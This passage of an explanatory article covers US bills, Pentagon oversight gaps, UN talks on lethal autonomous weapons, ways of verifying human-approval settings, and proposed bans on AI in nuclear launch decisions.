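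Senator Adam Schiff's proposed *HALO Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) comes closer to covering planning software. It would apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to recommend targets or courses of action, and it would have the military assign accountable individuals to each system. Investigators would then know whom to question if someone later removed the authorisation step. A program that only advises a staff might still fall outside the rule if officials don't count it as part of a weapon system.

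Some experts doubt that the Senate's text will change much. Tsotniashvili told Small Wars Journal that the text was a step forward but might preserve only "the appearance of human control" without ways to hold people accountable. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, added that developers' decisions matter more as systems become more autonomous. A law that regulates only the operator would then miss many of the choices that determine whom a weapon strikes.

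On 14 July the Senate voted 50–46 to begin debate on the bill, short of the votes needed, because Democrats objected to President Trump's military actions in Iran and to the level of spending. Eight days later the House passed its own version 219–206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. That version would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents. It would also order updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*.

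In early December, negotiators were close to releasing a compromise text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It was still unclear whether the text would include the sections on human control. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, but individual measures can be dropped late in the process. In 2025, lobbying backed by the White House got a measure on chip exports removed. If the human-control sections are dropped, their supporters may do better next year, because Democrats will lead both chambers in the new Congress, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

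### Auditors and testers

Someone also has to check whether the military follows the rules. In its report of 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office found unfilled oversight posts and uncertain monitoring, which suggests that the Pentagon has too few people to do this. Six of the ten officials surveyed said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations, so some teams were looking for problems. But even when a team identifies a risk before deployment, someone still has to notice if it leads to a fault afterwards.

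The Government Accountability Office recommended that the Pentagon address the staff shortage and clarify who is responsible for overseeing AI and when they should meet. The Pentagon agreed, but had made neither change by 22 October, KJZZ reports, and the auditors think it is unlikely to fill the vacancies. They can publish their findings but can't order the department to hire anyone. Leaving a post empty weakens oversight without repealing or waiving the directive, so it doesn't trigger any of the notices to Congress.

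The same problem could undermine the Senate's rules on testing. The committee's draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to make sure weapons work against an enemy who adapts. The Arms Control Association reports that the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Kelly's bill would also require the office to certify any autonomous weapon that can operate without human supervision, and would require retesting after each significant software update. If 20 weapons each had four such updates a year, they would need 80 rounds of retesting. A much smaller office would have to delay the updates or test them less thoroughly.

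The Senate draft would also give a proposed command for robotic and autonomous systems its own authority to test weapons, according to the National Law Review. That could speed up testing, but a command created to get autonomous weapons into service would have a reason to pass them, so independent testers would matter more.

Kelly's bill would have the military collect reports of incidents where software selected a target that went against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. The cases where nobody fired would show which of the software's mistakes people catch. Combined with investigations of wrongful strikes, they could give the first estimate from real operations of how well officers check the software's targets.

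### The Geneva conference

A US law can't bind Russia or China. Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that contains the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

At the convention's review conference in 2021, most governments wanted to start negotiating binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blames Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing those negotiations. The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead, but it attracted little support. The conference agreed only to hold ten days of further talks in 2022.

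The next review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, went somewhat further. Members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They left its legal force undecided, and the expert group developing it will make a recommendation. That group had agreed on possible elements of an instrument before the conference, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). The conference used "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

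Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, which forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had formally proposed treaty negotiations, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

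The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest. It regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October, according to Anews. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was more positive because a binding treaty is still possible.

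The 163 states could write a treaty elsewhere without Russian or American consent, as supporters of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions did. That would be faster, but the countries that most need restraining could stay out. The United States has preferred voluntary commitments, which large military powers accept more readily because they are easier to abandon. The Congressional Research Service reports that the 2023 US declaration on responsible military use of AI had 58 endorsements a year later.

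A treaty on autonomous weapons might also leave out most planning software, as the directive does.

### Checking a setting from outside

Even a binding treaty would need a way to check whether a rival's weapons wait for human approval. Suppose inspectors could visit a base on ten random days a year, and the base broke the treaty by using veto mode on 30 days that year. The inspectors would have about a 42% chance of missing every violation, even if the base hid nothing. If an administrator could switch the system back to consent mode while the inspectors were still at the gate, the inspectors would always miss the violations.

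A rule that requires a physical key between the software and the weapon would be easier to verify than a rule about a software setting, because hardware takes longer to change. A navy can't rewire its ships while inspectors wait to come aboard. Inspectors still couldn't tell whether the crew had left the key turned between visits.

Tamper-evident logs might help with verification. Each state could send the other its log's latest fingerprint every day, without revealing any of the entries. After a disputed strike, it could show inspectors the relevant entries, and the fingerprints would prove that nobody had altered them since. The method wouldn't prove that the entries were true when officers made them, and a state could cheat by keeping some weapons off the log. For now, this is only an idea, and states would have to trust each other enough to exchange fingerprints during a war.

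### Nuclear commitments

Rivals have found it easier to agree on nuclear weapons, perhaps because each thinks automatic launch would endanger its own country. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But their statement isn't a treaty, and Biden left office two months later. Either government could abandon the commitment in secret, and the other might not find out until a crisis.

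An American law would be harder to abandon, because a president who wanted automatic launch would need Congress to change it. In 2023, Senator Ed Markey and three House members from both parties sought to ban nuclear launches by AI. The Senate committee's draft would now forbid the Pentagon from using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This is broader than the Coons-Reed bill, which mentioned only launch.

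The ban would cover only the decision. Software could still assess whether an attack was under way, rank the responses and choose targets for each. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on 2 June that would ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left that provision out of its draft, according to the Arms Control Association.

Even a system like Perimeter might comply with the ban if an isolated duty officer made the final decision. To prevent this, a law would also have to specify what evidence from outside the software a person must have before ordering a launch.
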